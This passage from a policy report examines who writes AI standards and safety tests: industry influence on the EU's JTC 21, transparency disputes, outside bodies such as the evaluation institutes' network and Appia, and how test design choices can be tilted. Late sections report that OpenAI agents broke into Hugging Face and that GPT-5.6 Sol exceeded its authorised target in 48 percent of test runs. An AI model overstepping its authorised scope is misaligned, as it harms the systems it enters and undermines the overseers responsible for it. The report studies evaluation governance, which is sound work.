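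The Commission then assesses the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so a loosely worded standard could let a company approve a weak product without an outside check. If the standards fall short, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission cites it.

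### Two counts of one committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to find out who sits on JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants, and the committee's secretariat did not answer a request for one. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, added others from posts and conference profiles, and interviewed more than ten participants. It identified 143 people. The last row and the individual shares for corporations and consultancies are calculated from its figures.

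| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The study's best-known figure, 55 percent, combines corporations and consultancies. At least 15 people on the list, about a tenth, were current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Huawei, Amazon or Google. The claim that these companies dominate the committee therefore depends more on the interviews than on the count.

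The sample is also incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. The method may overstate the share of consultants, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect bias in who reports their membership. Consultants can win clients by advertising committee work on LinkedIn, while civil servants gain little from it.

JTC 21 surveyed its participants in spring 2025, and 146 of the 195 who were eligible replied, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In its reply to a later complaint, the European Commission said the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

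Both counts could be right if the survey treated consultants as independents. Moving the 24 consultants out of the industry group would cut its share in the first count from 55 to 38 percent. Whether industry has a majority may therefore depend on whom the consultants work for, which they don't have to disclose.

### One employer, several countries

A multinational with offices in several countries can join the national body in each. Speakers at JTC 21's meetings are identified only by name and country. An experienced participant told Corporate Europe Observatory about seven people from different countries who expressed very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from one company sitting in different national delegations and defending each other's comments.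 The first account is anonymous and the second comes from a critic of industry, but both describe the same practice, and the rules make it easy.

Company employees also help decide how countries vote. Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position agreed by the country's national committee, but industry has many seats on these committees too. It made up more than half of the French and British AI committees and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. An officer on one national committee said about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards.

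Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups. He added that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones. The Commission defended industry's role, saying the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. The study includes no response from the companies it accuses, including any explanation of why they had staff in several delegations.

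### Unions, consumer groups and small firms

EU law gives four organisations, which the EU helps to fund, a right to take part in European standards work. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers, ANEC represents consumers, ECOS represents environmental groups, and Small Business Standards (SBS) represents smaller companies. CEN-CENELEC (2026) told committee officers that these organisations can read working documents, observe technical committees and send experts to working groups. They can also comment at the enquiry and during the formal vote, but they cannot vote.

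These groups have more influence over drafting than their lack of a vote suggests. SBS leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important subjects in the Commission's request. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while ECOS mostly monitors the work. Other non-profit participants include 5Rights, a children's rights group, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

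In January 2023 JTC 21 set up an inclusiveness task group on the initiative of SBS and ETUC. ETUC chairs it, and ANEC recently became co-chair. The task group launched the survey and proposed measures to broaden participation. It also helps produce a newsletter that reports each draft's progress to about 500 subscribers. Outsiders can read the newsletter, but the proposals are on an internal platform.

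Access is harder for newcomers. One non-profit expert waited nine months to see the documents. The four organisations also have no automatic right to join ISO and IEC committees, which write some of the texts that Europe later adopts.

### What the public may read

In the *James Elliott Construction* case (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor their development in detail. Standards bodies normally sell their texts, but in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) the court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the harmonised standards that campaigners had requested.

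The Commission accepts the ruling but says the duty to disclose begins only when the Official Journal cites a standard. Under this view, the public can demand the cited standard but not the drafts and minutes that record who wrote it. The Commission argues that these documents have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes. The Commission replied that it did not know the affiliations, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to the committee, since their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that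 provide AI. That objection to the ban is sound, but it is a poor argument against disclosure, because experts can name their employers and still take part.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covers minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and concluded that the standards receive a meaningful review before the Commission approves them, but she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Her finding is about the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether companies dominate JTC 21.

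### How ISO and IEC texts enter

CEN and CENELEC often adopt an international standard instead of writing their own. At the end of 2023, 35 percent of CEN's standards came directly from ISO, and 81 percent of CENELEC's came from IEC. More than a third of JTC 21's projects closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. It found a listed editor for seven of those texts, and six of the seven editors worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM.

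Adoption as a European standard does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, without intending it to support the Act. By contrast, ETUC expects a planned ISO/IEC standard on logging to support at least part of the Act's record-keeping rules if the Commission approves it. Experts developed that standard for both international and European use, with ISO and IEC leading the work. JTC 21 is also adopting ISO/IEC 23282, a planned standard that will provide some of the method for SC 42's chatbot test.

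Chinese officials say one of their standards has already entered Europe this way. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told People's Daily Overseas Edition that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a Chinese-led standard on managing data quality. He called it an important technical reference for assessing compliance with EU AI rules.

The first part is plausible, because CEN and CENELEC adopt many ISO/IEC texts. The second part is at most loosely true. By October 2026 the Official Journal had cited only one standard for the AI Act, and it covers quality management, so following ISO/IEC 5259-4 gives no presumption of conformity. Europe's own standard on datasets was still a draft in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The claim would be much stronger if that standard required companies to follow the Chinese-led text, but no known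 European source confirms that the text has any such role.

### Did companies change the text?

The clearest dispute was over Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pressed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to fill this role. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject.

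The main objection was that "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a recruitment system wrongly rejects disabled applicants. Under the ISO meaning, a company could weigh the cost of complaints against the money the system saves. Under the Act's meaning, it would have to reduce the harm to applicants even if none of them complained.

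JTC 21 decided to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. The Commission later ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, and JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. JTC 21's draft on risk management also covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The companies appear to have lost on this question.

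Companies may have had more influence over how demanding the standards are. The same expert said that lobbying at ISO and IEC had often kept texts to recommendations, which cost companies less than requirements. Only requirements help give a presumption of conformity, so Europe had to write more of its own. When the Commission reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. Vague requirements would suit a company that assesses its own product, but committees also tend to write them when their members disagree. The Commission did not say companies had caused the problem.

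*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. Companies have an incentive to do this, but nobody has publicly identified a clause in a harmonised standard that they weakened.

### Missed deadlines and a shortcut

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. Some participants suspected large companies of stalling so that the work would stay at ISO, but they offered no documents to prove it. A simpler explanation is that the Act entered into force only eight months before the first deadline, and harmonised standards had never before had to deal with fundamental rights.

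In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. According to Longterm Wiki, a standard due in late 2026 could skip the separate formal vote if its enquiry vote was positive.

The procedural objection to skipping the formal vote is that countries could no longer reject a text after the working group had revised it. The group could make hundreds of changes after the enquiry and publish the result. Countries that voted on Office Open XML had a similar problem, because they never saw a revised text. Skipping the vote would also remove one of the two stages at which unions and consumer groups can comment. In favour of skipping it, CEN and CENELEC's existing rules allowed this, and the Commission still reviews every standard before citing it.

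The quality management draft, the first to reach an enquiry, could not use the shortcut. In January 2026 it fell short on both the number of countries in favour and the population they represented, and it received 1,288 comments. The working group arranged a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss the disputed answers, and CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

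National bodies therefore rejected a draft and forced another round of work. Anyone can compare the finished standard with the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). But the comments are internal, so readers cannot tell from the two texts whether a company, a union or a government asked for a particular change.

A 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as education and justice, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. The missing standards were one of the stated reasons for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

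The delay gave many providers 16 more months without these obligations, which may benefit them more than a weaker clause would. That doesn't prove they caused the delay. It may also have hurt smaller companies, which rely more on standards to work out what the law requires.

Here is the latest known stage of the main texts:

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
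| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft in three parts, July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Draft, July 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language systems | Approved with comments, early 2026 |

The only standard in force for the Act is thus a management standard, not an evaluation standard. In February 2026, JTC 21 was also about to send the Commission a draft on accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité's July list of main projects does not include that subject, but the list is selective, so JTC 21 may have moved the work to another document.

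### The Code of Practice

The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It points their developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which covers how to evaluate models and reduce the most serious risks. Following the Code does not give a presumption of conformity.

Developers had privileged access to the drafting of the AI Code of Practice, through workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. The chairs were independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the work. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports Corporate Europe Observatory's accusation that large companies pressed the Commission to weaken the text. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

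The pressure did not remove every costly commitment. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Code requires extensive measures on cybersecurity and the prevention of misuse, while the Act gives misuse relatively little attention. The drafters published a first version in November 2024, so a critic can look for evaluation duties that later versions dropped or weakened. To attribute such a change to the developers, the critic would also need to know what the developers asked for in their workshops and what reasons the chairs gave for accepting it.

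## Are AI safety tests being standardised outside the formal bodies?

Government institutes and AI companies have formed their own groups, which are writing many of the methods for testing the most capable models. The EU's Code of Practice also came from outside the standards bodies. Nobody has to follow the groups' texts, but buyers can ask for them in contracts and standards bodies can adopt them later.

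### The network of government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members don't include China, India or any Latin American country.

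The network's members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, coordinates the network in 2026.

The points of agreement are mostly rules of good scientific practice. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, suit the test to that aim, check their results for errors and estimate the uncertainty. They should report each test separately, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They should also consider other languages and cultures, where a model's safeguards may work differently.

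Companies and governments have more reason to argue over the questions members had not settled. These include whether a test needs a "risk model" (a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm), what evaluators should do first when money is short, what they should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

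Three institutes have since published their own answers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help attackers or spoil the test, such as data on chemical weapons. France's advised evaluators to start from the decision the test will inform and to run light tests first. Singapore's described how to build realistic tests of whole systems.

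In July 2026 the network completed its first joint guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for independent evaluators who use existing tests in which a program, often another language model, marks the answers. Under the guide, evaluators should mark every model's answers the same way and check a sample of the automatic marks against human judgement. They may vary the prompts between models to find out the most each model can do.

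The guide focuses most on "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to show what it can do. Suppose a model can complete 40 of 100 hacking tasks but normally refuses 30 of those 40. An evaluator who accepts the refusals will report a score of 10, while one who rewords the prompts might report 40. A developer that wants its model to look harmless would prefer the evaluator to accept the refusals. The guide lets an evaluator who is looking for the model's upper limit keep adjusting the prompts, but says they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

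The guide doesn't cover red teaming or tests of safeguards, agents or how a model tends to behave. The ITU's tests for foundation models have a similar gap, but the network states its omissions openly and plans to work on agents next. It chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them.

### The American centre and its consortium

The network's guide builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide to automated tests from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the part of NIST that writes AI testing guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

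CAISI released its guide as a draft for public comment, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Neither of the network's two announcements mentions a comment period, a vote or an appeal. Commenting on the American draft may therefore have been the clearest way for someone outside the ten governments to influence the international guide.

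NIST also said that CAISI takes part in the network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "advocate for U.S. interests". Like China's published plans for standards, these statements are evidence of intent. But none of the eight points of agreement obviously favours American models, and other members' evaluators would have noticed a biased method, since they run such tests themselves.

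NIST also runs an AI Consortium, which it reorganised in May 2026, dropping "Safety" from the name. It had about 280 members by then, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Members include Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, non-profits, and state and local governments, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. Foreign organisations can apply, but individuals can't. NIST vets applicants and accepts suitable ones in the order they applied.

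One of the consortium's six task groups writes "zero drafts" on testing, preliminary standards that NIST wants to be as thorough as possible before they go to a standards body. Another deals with chemical and biological security. NIST can change this programme to suit government priorities. On its page for applicants, updated in October 2026, NIST describes the aim as measuring "super intelligence", the term the United States reportedly wanted in the ITU's resolution on AI.

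The public has had little information about the consortium's work. FedScoop reported in May that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements since 2024, and NIST now promises the full list of activities only to members. Members can't easily inform the public themselves because, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, they may publicly describe the consortium only in one set paragraph and must send any opinion article to NIST for clearance.

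Without this restriction, a company might advertise its membership as government approval of its products. But the restriction could also stop a member from complaining that a rival had skewed a zero draft. Public complaints helped expose the packed Swedish vote on Office Open XML.

### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found, aims to turn general standards into criteria that an assessor can check. For example, if a standard requires a developer to guard against misuse, an Appia specification could set out what evidence an assessor should accept. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit best known for open-source software, launched Appia on 17 June 2026 with 13 members (Linux Foundation, 2026).

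Six of the founders mainly use AI in other products and services: Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer Arm supply models, platforms or computing technology. Nemko and Naaia help to assess AI systems, and Armilla AI insures them. Members write the specifications, according to the Appia Foundation's *Translating global standards into assessable criteria for the AI value chain*. The founders include no university, consumer group or Chinese company, though Appia plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society.

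Appia's design lets a company that builds on another company's model rely on the supplier's evidence about that model. A hospital software company, for example, might test only its own additions. This saves repeated work, but a weak criterion for models would affect every product built on them. The founders that buy models have a reason to resist a weak criterion, because each remains accountable for its own use of a model. An insurer also loses money if a lenient test misses a risk.

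Appia belongs to the Joint Development Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that gives such projects a standard charter. The Joint Development Foundation's *Membership Agreement* for Overture Maps, a digital mapping project, shows how the charter works. A steering committee governs the project and seeks consensus. If it can't reach consensus, at least three-quarters of the members entitled to vote must agree. A company and its subsidiaries share one vote, so a multinational can't gain extra votes through its subsidiaries, as it can at some formal bodies.

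The same charter promises "balance" but sets no limit on how many seats one industry may hold. Contributors, the lowest of three membership levels, can't vote on decisions that need a three-quarters majority. A member who disputes a steering committee decision must appeal to that committee and its chair. Members also need permission to disclose what happens in the project. Appia may have changed some of these terms. If it kept them and all 13 founders had a vote, ten could carry a decision and four could block one. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Arm could then block a test that everyone else wanted, but would need six more votes to pass one.

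OpenAI presents Appia as a way to make safety practices comparable between companies and countries. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company describes the Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, as a foundation for practices that others can check and improve. It also takes part in SC 42, the NIST consortium and the Frontier Model Forum, where it can promote the same approach. It is open about this, and other large companies do much the same.

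### Company safety frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit group of leading AI developers, founded in 2023. Among other things, it aims to identify best practices and support standards for managing the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. To join, companies must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page, and must have a record of work on safety. These requirements exclude universities and campaign groups.

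The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* explains that member companies fund the forum and their representatives sit on its board. The page says the forum does not lobby and works with others, but it describes no procedure for outsiders to object to the forum's advice. It would be unreasonable to expect one from a trade group that only publishes recommendations, but it would be a concern if a standards body copied those recommendations without opening them to challenge.

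Much of the forum's subject matter comes from companies' safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and specify the safeguards a company will add when a model reaches one. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO and IEC standards on risk. The frameworks were better on some points that matter for frontier AI, including incident reporting and external testing, which the general standards rarely cover.

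Companies often did not explain why they had chosen a threshold, or how a test result relates to the likelihood and severity of harm. Suppose a company adds safeguards once a model answers half the questions in a virology test. An assessor can check the model's score, but not whether half is the right threshold. If a standard copied that threshold, one company's unexplained choice would bind its competitors too.

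Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards require reasons for each threshold and link it to the likelihood and severity of harm. Standards writers could then use the companies' experience without accepting their thresholds unexamined.

### Tests with Chinese authors

At a side event of a UN conference in Geneva in April 2024, the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-profit, released two standards for testing the security of generative AI and language models. Feng reports in *China's Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia* that researchers from Nvidia, Meta and other organisations wrote the first. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Ant, Baidu and Tencent were among its reviewers. Employees of Ant, which has its own language model, wrote the second.

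American companies wrote much of the first text and Chinese companies helped to review it, so it doesn't fit a simple story of national rivalry. Both texts do fit the broader worry about developers writing tests for their own kind of product. Feng, writing in the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Ant's affiliate Alibaba, called them the first global standards in the field, but that describes their intended role more than their status. Feng does not report how the academy approved them or whether anyone could appeal.

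CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry, has its own AI safety benchmark. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, report that the benchmark's "content safety" category includes "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. A model that gives a foreign government's view of Taiwan could presumably score lower on safety without being more dangerous.

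Wong and Fedasiuk argue that the spread of Chinese rules would help Chinese companies export their models and would raise American companies' costs. They want the United States to take a larger part in international AI governance. Their warning would apply to the benchmark if another country or a standards body adopted its political category. There is no sign of that so far, even in the headings of the ITU benchmark that a CAICT employee apparently helped to edit.

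The American centre also connects testing with national values in its statement about the network. However, CAICT has put political positions into the scoring, and the network's published guidance contains nothing comparable.

### Who can take part, and who can object?

| Group or text | Who takes part | Who decides | What outsiders can read | How they can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Government bodies; companies and civil society attend some meetings | The members | Points of agreement and a guide | No formal route announced |
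| CAISI | NIST staff | CAISI | Draft and final guides | Public comment on drafts |
| NIST AI Consortium | Organisations that NIST selects | NIST | Official announcements; the full list of activities is for members | No formal route announced |
| Appia Foundation | Member organisations | Members, under a steering committee | Its specifications | An advisory board is planned |
| Frontier Model Forum | Qualifying frontier AI companies | A board of member companies | Its best practices | No formal route announced |
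| World Digital Technology Academy | Staff of technology companies and others | Unclear | The 2024 standards | Unclear |
| CAICT benchmark | CAICT | CAICT | At least its categories | No known route |

Of these groups, only CAISI is known to have asked the public to comment on a draft test method. None is known to let people appeal a decision to someone independent of those who made it.

### How these texts reach ISO and IEC

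A member of an outside group can propose a formal standard based on methods it already uses. Singapore, a member of the institutes' network, did this with its chatbot test at SC 42, and the network's guide refers to two of Singapore's testing resources. NIST's zero drafts would work similarly. A standards body could still rewrite them, but a detailed draft tends to shape the discussion.

People also carry ideas between groups. James Gealy, the editor of SC 42's chatbot test, is the second author of the comparison of company frameworks, and a co-author works for MLCommons, an SC 42 liaison. Because they published their analysis, other experts can check whether a draft follows it and argue against it.

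Appia could use a faster route to formal standardisation. JTC 1 lets approved outside organisations submit their texts directly as "publicly available specifications". It approved Appia's host in 2020, according to the Linux Foundation's *Joint Development Foundation Adds a Path for Formal International Standardization* (2020). The following year, the host's format for listing software components became ISO/IEC 5962, according to the Linux Foundation's *SPDX Becomes Internationally Recognized Standard for Software Bill of Materials* (2021).

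*Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission* (Newberry, 2023) explains the steps to the host's other projects. A project formats its text, ISO staff spend about eight weeks processing and translating it, and national bodies then vote for three months. The process takes six to nine months, compared with 24 to 36 months for a standard that ISO and IEC write themselves. It skips the earlier committee stages, as the fast track for Office Open XML did.

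Before the vote, the project discusses its text with the relevant committees. Newberry advised projects to respect the committees' guidance but noted that projects did not have to change anything. The submitter also keeps control of later revisions. If approved, the text becomes an international standard, which makes it easier for governments to use in procurement.

Every national body can vote in this ballot, unlike the ballot on SC 42's chatbot test, but the vote comes late in the process. Appia has not announced that it will use this route, and says only that standards bodies may adopt some of its specifications through their normal processes.

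### Speed, expertise and balance

One argument for these groups is their speed. The network went from points of agreement to a guide in five months, while ISO normally reviews a standard every five years. Tests of frontier models can become useless much sooner than that, once the best models get nearly everything right or the test questions leak into their training data.

So far, though, the network has been quick mainly on the easier subjects. It postponed tests of agents and safeguards, and its members left several difficult questions open. Speed is less of an advantage if the network produces general advice first and leaves the disputed parts of a safety test for later.

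The case for expertise is stronger. Developers know how their models fail and control access to them before release. OpenAI says CAISI and UK AISI tested its models' capabilities and its safeguards against biological misuse, and their work led to specific improvements, according to the company. A committee of national delegates without access to the models could hardly have designed those tests. But access can make an institute dependent on the companies it tests, so it may hesitate to publish a method they dislike.

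Critics can object that developers are helping to write their own tests without any firm rule on balance. The formal bodies' own record partly answers this objection. Europe's AI committee and the ITU's tests show that formal bodies struggle with balance too, and ISO and IEC judged the appeals over Office Open XML themselves.

This reply shows that formal rules are often weak, but they can still help objectors, as IEEE's rule against domination and SC 27's definition of consensus did. Someone outside Appia or the Frontier Model Forum has no comparable rule to invoke.

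IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests a division of labour in which the network supplies expertise and speed to wider forums and gains legitimacy from their broader membership. This could work if the wider forums can still change the text they receive. A zero draft sent to a working group would leave more room for changes than a finished specification whose owner can refuse them.

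There is no evidence yet that anyone has captured these texts. Appia was still drafting its specifications in mid-2026, so critics had no finished clause to compare with an alternative. Once Appia publishes criteria for models, critics can compare those criteria with the founders' safety frameworks. A close match would be a reason to ask whether members had proposed stricter criteria and, if so, why the group rejected them. Under the standard charter, members would need permission to answer.

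## Are AI safety tests easier to capture than telecom standards?

AI safety tests are probably easier to capture than radio standards, because a lenient test doesn't stop products from working and the companies it favours have few rivals with a reason to object. But for now companies have less to gain from capturing a test, since few laws require a particular one.

### How a bad standard comes to light

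A fault in a radio specification becomes clear when phones fail to connect, and rivals usually find it earlier in simulations. A weak safety test is harder to detect because somebody has to encounter a rare failure that the test missed, recognise it and trace it back to the test.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI over its whole working life, cites findings that fewer than half of organisations, and 9 percent of small firms, monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, drift and misuse. Even among AI medical tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, only 9 percent have a plan for surveillance after release.

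Without monitoring, an absence of reported problems can be mistaken for success. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that when a model passes its tests and causes no incident, people take this as validating both the model and the tests, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests. Standards writers also get little feedback. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) found no shared method for measuring whether an AI standard achieves its goals.

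Older standards can hide faults too. The random number generator with the suspected NSA back door worked normally for its users, and a phone with an unnecessary patented feature still connects. A serious AI incident can also expose a gap in testing, but only after the harm is done. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI responded with a new test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope.

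### What there is to win

The owner of a patent essential to the 5G standard can collect royalties on every 5G phone. A test method offers patent owners much less, because it consists mostly of questions, instructions and scoring rules, and far fewer people run tests than buy phones. A developer can instead win a low pass mark or a test that suits its own product.

In telecom, a royalty for Huawei is a cost to Ericsson, so Ericsson has a reason to check Huawei's claims. A low pass mark on an AI safety test saves every developer money, and developers with average products lose nothing by it. Developers on a committee are therefore likely to catch a clause that favours one of them, but less likely to object to one that is lenient to all of them.

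Some companies would still resist lenient tests. A developer with an unusually safe model gains from a test that shows it is safer than its competitors' models, and buyers and insurers bear some of the losses when a test is too lenient. A large developer might also want a demanding test because smaller competitors can't afford it, so proposing a strict test doesn't prove that a company is acting in good faith.

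### Who has the models

Ericsson could simulate Huawei's error-correcting code in its own laboratory, but an outsider can't examine a closed AI model in the same way. Independent auditors typically have access only to public APIs, the interfaces through which customers use a model, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article about a new non-profit that promotes such audits. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), lists what outside experts would need to set good standards, including versions of the model without its safeguards and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). A developer that controls this access can decide who is able to show that a proposed test is too easy.

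The British and American institutes have had some of this access, so developers don't have a complete monopoly. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, are instead concerned that authority is shifting from specialists in fields such as privacy, civil rights and consumer protection to AI experts. They argue that this happens because the companies that make and sell AI also help to design its evaluations, and people then describe these evaluations in the language of standards, which suggests consensus and expertise. The concern is fair, but a sound test needs both kinds of knowledge, because a privacy lawyer who doesn't know how models fail could easily write a test that developers can game.

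### The choices that can tilt a test

An evaluation standard has to settle, or leave open, at least seven matters:

| Choice | Version that helps a weak product | Honest reason for the same version |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards covered | Omit the hazard it handles worst | Nobody has a reliable test for that hazard |
| Effort to draw out a capability | Use default prompts and accept refusals | Most users do the same |
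| Number of attempts | Allow one per task | Repeated runs cost money |
| Pass mark | Set it just below current scores | A higher mark would fail every product |
| Who runs the test | The developer | It knows the system and has full access |
| Secrecy of test items | Publish them in advance | Others can check them for errors |
| What the tester reports | The average result | One number is easier to compare |

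Each choice has a respectable reason, so the wording alone rarely reveals a motive. The choices can still have large effects. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple aspects of their design.

A clear example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a model must work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 percent with a different one. Both harnesses let a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, but the second also preserves its internal reasoning between requests.

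The difference in effort settings explains little of the gap between the two headline scores. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 98.6 percent with the other. Reducing the effort to medium cut the first score to 38.6 percent and left the second almost unchanged. The standard harness was also more expensive to run, so cost doesn't justify using it.

ARC Prize published both scores, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9 percent score in its opening paragraph. High scores on a test of general ability are good publicity. On a test of hacking skill, the same company might prefer the harness that produced the 62.7 percent score. If a standard required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 percent, the choice of harness would decide whether they applied.

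Testers also have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta's safety tests of Llama 3 on this point. Meta tested whether the model would comply with harmful requests, but did not account for users removing the safeguards, which they could do cheaply by fine-tuning. The tests therefore gave little evidence of what a determined user could make the model do after its release.

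The developer often chooses the hazard, runs the test and reports the result. OpenAI did all three with the test it built after the Hugging Face incident. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI was well placed to build this test because it had first-hand knowledge of the incident. But how reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of runs. Zero failures in 100 runs, for example, would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

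Hiring an outside evaluator only partly solves the problem, since the evaluator may want to be hired again. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned their fees from the issuers they rated. It also simulates a market with a financially dependent evaluator, in which one developer gained about eight percentage points of market share while slightly reducing its spending on safety. The simulation assumed no delay in reporting results, which exaggerates the effect, and average safety across the market hardly changed.

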